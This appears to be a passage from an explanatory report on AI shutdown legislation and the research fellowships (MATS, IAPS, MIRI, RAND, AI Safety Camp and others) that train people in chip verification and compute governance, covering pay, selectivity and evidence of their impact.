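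Shutdown decisions are particularly difficult in security, where OpenAI expects AI models to do most of the work soon, including defending against other models. If the same model were attacking some networks and protecting others, a complete shutdown would also remove the protection. The department would do better to suspend only the accounts or abilities involved in the attack, if it could identify them in time.

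### Secrecy

Under the bill, any nonpublic information that companies submit is exempt from federal, state and local freedom-of-information laws. Some secrecy is necessary, because an incident report may describe a weakness that other attackers could use. Companies may also be more candid if competitors and plaintiffs can't read what they submit.

But the exemption has no time limit and applies even after a company has fixed the weakness. Outsiders would have trouble finding out whether the department had ignored a serious warning or acted on a weak one. Users affected by an order would receive notice where practicable. Congress would receive a report on each order, but the bill sets no deadline for the report and doesn't require a public version.

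## Fellowships that train researchers in this area

The AI Kill Switch Act and the Chip Security Act would each give a government department less than a year to draft technical rules. Both departments would need people who understand AI hardware and the law, but universities usually teach these subjects separately. Several think tanks and nonprofits try to train people in both through fellowships, which are short research posts, usually paid, with an experienced supervisor.

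### Why one specialty isn't enough

A government that wants chips to count the operations in a training run needs experts from several fields. A cryptographer can keep the chips' owner from forging the reports, and a chip-security engineer can make the counter hard to tamper with. Someone also has to know how training works, because a run is spread over thousands of chips and no single counter can measure it all. A lawyer has to determine which operations the law counts, because a working device could still report a different total from the one the law defines.

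One solution is to bring the specialists together, as O'Gara and colleagues did at their 2024 workshop, which led to a paper with ten authors. A fellowship is instead meant to teach one person enough about the neighboring subjects to work with specialists in them. Three months is too short to learn chip design, so most programs choose people who already have one useful skill and pair them with a mentor.

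### Five programs with work on chips or compute law

MATS is a nonprofit whose fellowship, run mainly in Berkeley and London, covers AI alignment, security and governance. One group in its Policy and Governance track studies data center inspections, export controls and distributed training. Another studies verification under Mauricio Baker of RAND, who led the study of verification "layers" described earlier. Baker meets fellows for about an hour a week in total and comments on their plans and drafts.

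Baker is also one of the 2026 mentors listed in IAPS's *AI Policy Fellowship Spring 2027*, as is Onni Aarne, who co-wrote *Secure, Governable Chips* and helped design FlexHEG. IAPS fellows spend two weeks together in Washington and then ten weeks on a project, meeting weekly with their mentor.

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) ran a smaller program in summer 2026, partly to find people to hire. *Announcing* (Brewer and Barnett, 2025), the notice of the program, suggested projects on several open questions, including which signals best reveal training when a chip's owner is trying to disguise it and how well bandwidth limits would restrict clusters. Fellows chose a project in the first week and had seven weeks to finish it.

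RAND offers longer posts at its Center on AI, Security, and Technology, whose research areas include compute. AI Safety Camp, the least formal of the five, forms online teams around projects the organizers have already selected.

| Program | Length and dates | Pay | Location |
|---|---|---|---|
| MATS | 12 weeks, 19 January to 10 April 2027 | $6,400 a month, plus housing, meals and travel | Berkeley or London |
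| IAPS | 12 weeks, 22 February to 14 May 2027 | $18,000, or $24,000 for senior fellows; $3,000 more in Washington or London | Washington, London or remote |
| MIRI | 8 weeks in summer 2026 | $1,200 a week | Remote, with one week in Berkeley |
| RAND | Usually six months, renewable for up to three years | $40,000 to $200,000 in the US | US or UK offices, or remote |
| AI Safety Camp | Three months; the tenth camp ran from January to April 2025 | Stipends only if donations cover them | Online |

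The source for RAND's fellowship terms is an AI-written job-board listing, *Fellows, Center on AI, Security, and Technology*, so applicants should confirm them. MIRI has no plans for another fellowship in the near future, according to its *Recommendations for people getting into technical AI*, but it has published the reading lists it gave its fellows.

The larger programs are selective. MATS (2026) reports that about 2,200 people applied for summer 2026, and a cohort has around 120 places, or one for every 18 applicants. Applicants choose a track and then mentors, who may set their own tests before the final interviews. IAPS expects to take up to 45 people in 2027, selected through a written task, a recorded interview and a live interview. It looks mainly for good judgment and doesn't expect technical expertise.

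RAND's fellows must be able to get an American or British security clearance. That makes sense for work with governments, but it excludes most researchers from other countries. This is a drawback because a device like FlexHEG is useful only if rival governments trust its design.

GovAI in London and ERA in Cambridge would also suit someone interested in compute rules, though neither advertises hardware projects. GovAI's *UK Winter Fellowship 2027, Research Track* pays £12,000 for 12 weeks from 18 January and lets fellows choose their own topic. Applicants take an automated reasoning test and a paid work test before an interview. GovAI's *DC Winter Fellowship 2027*, in Washington, pays $21,000. ERA pays £10,000 for ten weeks and has a track for technical AI governance.

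### From a question to a result

The "Pause Button" paper came from one of these programs, the tenth AI Safety Camp, which sponsored the project. Farhan Shafiq led it. Al Ramiah and seven colleagues wanted to know how governments could stop every training run above a certain size.

They collected mechanisms that other people had proposed, mainly in a MIRI report, and worked out who would set, enforce and check the rules for each. They then looked for lessons in the nuclear and chemical weapons treaties, an agreement on arms exports, and the American program to speed up COVID-19 vaccines. They had no laboratory and didn't try to build anything. The camp ended in April 2025 and the paper is dated 2 September, so the project took about twice as long as the camp.

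This was a sensible use of a few months. The paper gives newcomers an overview of the options, but the team couldn't test whether any of the mechanisms would withstand an attack. At least one author, Raymond Koopmanschap, kept working in the area and co-wrote *How to Catch a GPU* the following year.

RAND has a looser connection to the paper by O'Gara and colleagues, which came out of the workshop. Gabriel Kulp, one of the paper's three lead authors, was a Technology and Security Policy Fellow at RAND at the time, but according to a footnote, the views are Kulp's own. Kulp had already led RAND's 2024 report on offline licensing and fixed sets, and later worked on Baker's verification study. A fellow who can stay for up to three years has a much better chance of following up a question in this way.

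Some legal projects produce meetings and advice rather than a paper. Yvette Bourcicot, a lawyer and former senior Army official, joined the cohort described in IAPS's *2026 AI Policy Fellows*. She worked with the Future Society, a think tank, on putting several states' AI safety laws into practice, and brought senior people together to develop verification tools and policy. Such work may affect a law more than a report would, but it leaves outsiders with little to evaluate.

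MIRI suggested a more conventional legal project on whether the US president has the power to halt AI development, a question that Lieu and Moran's bill later made more pressing. The project needs no equipment, and seven weeks is enough time to review the emergency statutes and write a useful memo.

### Where fellows go afterwards

MATS has 631 alumni and reports that 75% of those who finished before 2026 work in AI safety or security. It also reports more than 215 publications. For *Where do AI Safety Fellows go?*, Chris Clay looked up over 600 current and former fellows of nine programs, including MATS, GovAI, ERA and IAPS, and found preliminary signs that about 80% were still in the field.

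Neither figure separates hardware and compute law from the rest of AI safety. Both count a graduate who tests chatbots the same as one who studies chip security, so the programs could look very successful while training hardly anyone who can design an off-switch.

The figures also don't show what the fellows would have done without the fellowships. *Do AI safety talent programmes work?* (Thomas-Walters, 2026) audited 17 programs, including MATS, ERA, SPAR and AI Safety Camp. None had published a comparison with similar people who didn't take part. Only two gave the response rate for the survey behind their claims, and one gave the full cost of each successful outcome. The audit didn't cover GovAI, IAPS, MIRI or RAND.

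When a fellow gets a job in the field, the fellowship has added a researcher only if the fellow wouldn't have found similar work anyway and the employer wouldn't have hired somebody equally good. Thomas-Walters points out that 30% of surveyed MATS alumni would have taken part without a stipend. People that determined might well have entered the field on their own.

Ryan Kidd of MATS replied that the program mainly aims to get talented people into the field sooner. In an older MATS survey that Kidd cited, 10% of alumni said the program had brought forward a publication by more than six months, and another 14% said by one to six months. Saving time is useful in a field where designing a chip takes years, but these figures rest on the alumni's own guesses about when they would have published without the program.

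### A comparison the programs could make

Thomas-Walters proposes a fairly cheap test. The larger programs score their applicants, and those just below the cutoff are probably much like those just above it. A researcher could use past scores to identify both groups and compare how many in each work full-time on AI safety 18 months after the decision. The programs would need the applicants' consent or another legal basis for using their data, but wouldn't have to turn away anyone they wanted.

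The main difficulty is sample size. Suppose 75% of fellows and 60% of applicants who narrowly missed selection were working in the field after 18 months. A study would need about 150 people in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting that difference. If only 30 fellows in each cohort scored close to the cutoff, a program would need five cohorts to reach that number. Programs could reach it sooner by pooling their data. Even then, the result would apply to borderline applicants, and a program's strongest fellows may account for most of its value.

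A study like this is probably impossible for hardware specialists alone because there are too few of them. For each of its chip and compute projects, a program could at least publish what the project produced and whether the fellow still works on the subject a few years later.

AI Safety Camp has come closest to an independent evaluation. It commissioned *Impact Assessment of AI Safety Camp (Arb Research)*, in which Holton and Yagudin estimated what share of participants became safety researchers because of the camp. They looked up the careers of 101 people before and after three earlier camps. Their estimate was 5% to 10%, but it fell to 1.6%, or four people out of 249, assuming the camp converted nobody who didn't answer the survey.

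At the higher rates, a team of eight like the "Pause Button" group would produce less than one new researcher on average. The estimate has no comparison group and involves a good deal of judgment, and Arb's directors are former participants. It is still more informative than a placement rate because it is meant to exclude people who were already on their way into the field.

Evidence of influence on lawmakers is weaker still. RAND's *Technical AI Policy Research Scientist*, a job advertisement, claims that the White House and the EU and UK governments have used its technology center's research, and that former staff have moved to the National Security Council and the Commerce Department. These claims cover the whole center and don't connect a fellow's work to a particular law.

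### Twelve weeks without a chip laboratory

A fellow who starts in January has to finish by April. That is enough time to compare statutes, simulate a network limit or record the signals a GPU gives off during training, but not to design a security module, which takes years.

The programs partly address this by offering extensions. MATS offers another six to 12 months at $7,680 a month and accepts more than 80% of the fellows who apply. Over half of the last IAPS cohort stayed for an extra four to 12 weeks. ERA funds its best fellows for at least six more months. These extensions give fellows enough time to finish a paper or a software prototype, but not to make a chip.

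Equipment is a harder limit. MATS gives fellows on its technical tracks up to $16,000 a month for computing. At $2 an hour, that rents about 11 H100s around the clock, which is plenty for testing a method of detecting training. But a cloud company won't let a customer open a chip or aim a laser at it. To test whether an owner could extract an H100's private key, a fellow would need a chip that could be destroyed in the process, at around $30,000, and a laboratory with specialists in this kind of attack.

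The fellowships also seem to attract few such people. None of the 28 fellows in IAPS's 2026 cohort mentions designing chips or testing their security in their biography. The cohort includes lawyers, diplomats, soldiers and AI engineers, one of whom worked on AI software at Intel. One computer science student lists hardware-enabled verification as an interest. That is a reasonable mix for a policy program, and Aarne's mentoring helps, but other people will have to do the engineering.

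Chip companies could fill the gap in these fellowships by lending engineers as mentors or letting fellows work in their laboratories. Nvidia opposes off-switches, so it has little reason to help fellows study them. Location verification would be an easier place to start, since Nvidia already sells software that monitors its chips.

### Few funders and familiar names

A handful of donors can decide how many people study a subject this small. Thomas-Walters puts total spending on AI safety talent programs at $70 million or more. Kidd said that Coefficient Giving, a large grantmaker in the field, had investigated MATS's impact in detail several times but never published the results. Other donors therefore can't check the reasoning in those reviews, and smaller programs can't learn from it, though the reviews may well be better informed than anything an outsider could write.

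Better-funded programs don't seem to be more open. AI Safety Camp, which published the unflattering estimate above, had raised $45,115 of the $300,000 it hoped for when Ellen appealed for donations in *11th edition of AI Safety Camp*. Kidd suspected that the camp commissioned the review because its fundraising was going badly, and that richer programs had less incentive to do the same.

The programs also share people and ideas. Baker works at RAND and mentors for both MATS and IAPS. At least five of the 28 IAPS fellows had previously held another AI research fellowship, at places such as MATS, GovAI and the Institute for Law and AI. In Clay's larger sample, over 10% went on to another fellowship. Repeat fellowships can give someone time to learn a difficult subject, but they take places that could go to a chip engineer from outside the field.

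A fellow whose mentor has spent years designing an off-switch may find it awkward to conclude that the idea is a mistake. Some programs do invite that kind of challenge. GovAI says it looks for even-handed research, and Brewer and Barnett asked fellows to investigate whether current chips are too insecure for remote verification, as researchers in this field, including MIRI's, have often assumed. If existing chips were secure enough, perhaps with cameras watching them, governments could begin verification years earlier. Hardware-security specialists with no stake in the answer are best placed to find out, but they are unlikely to be in a twelve-week policy fellowship.
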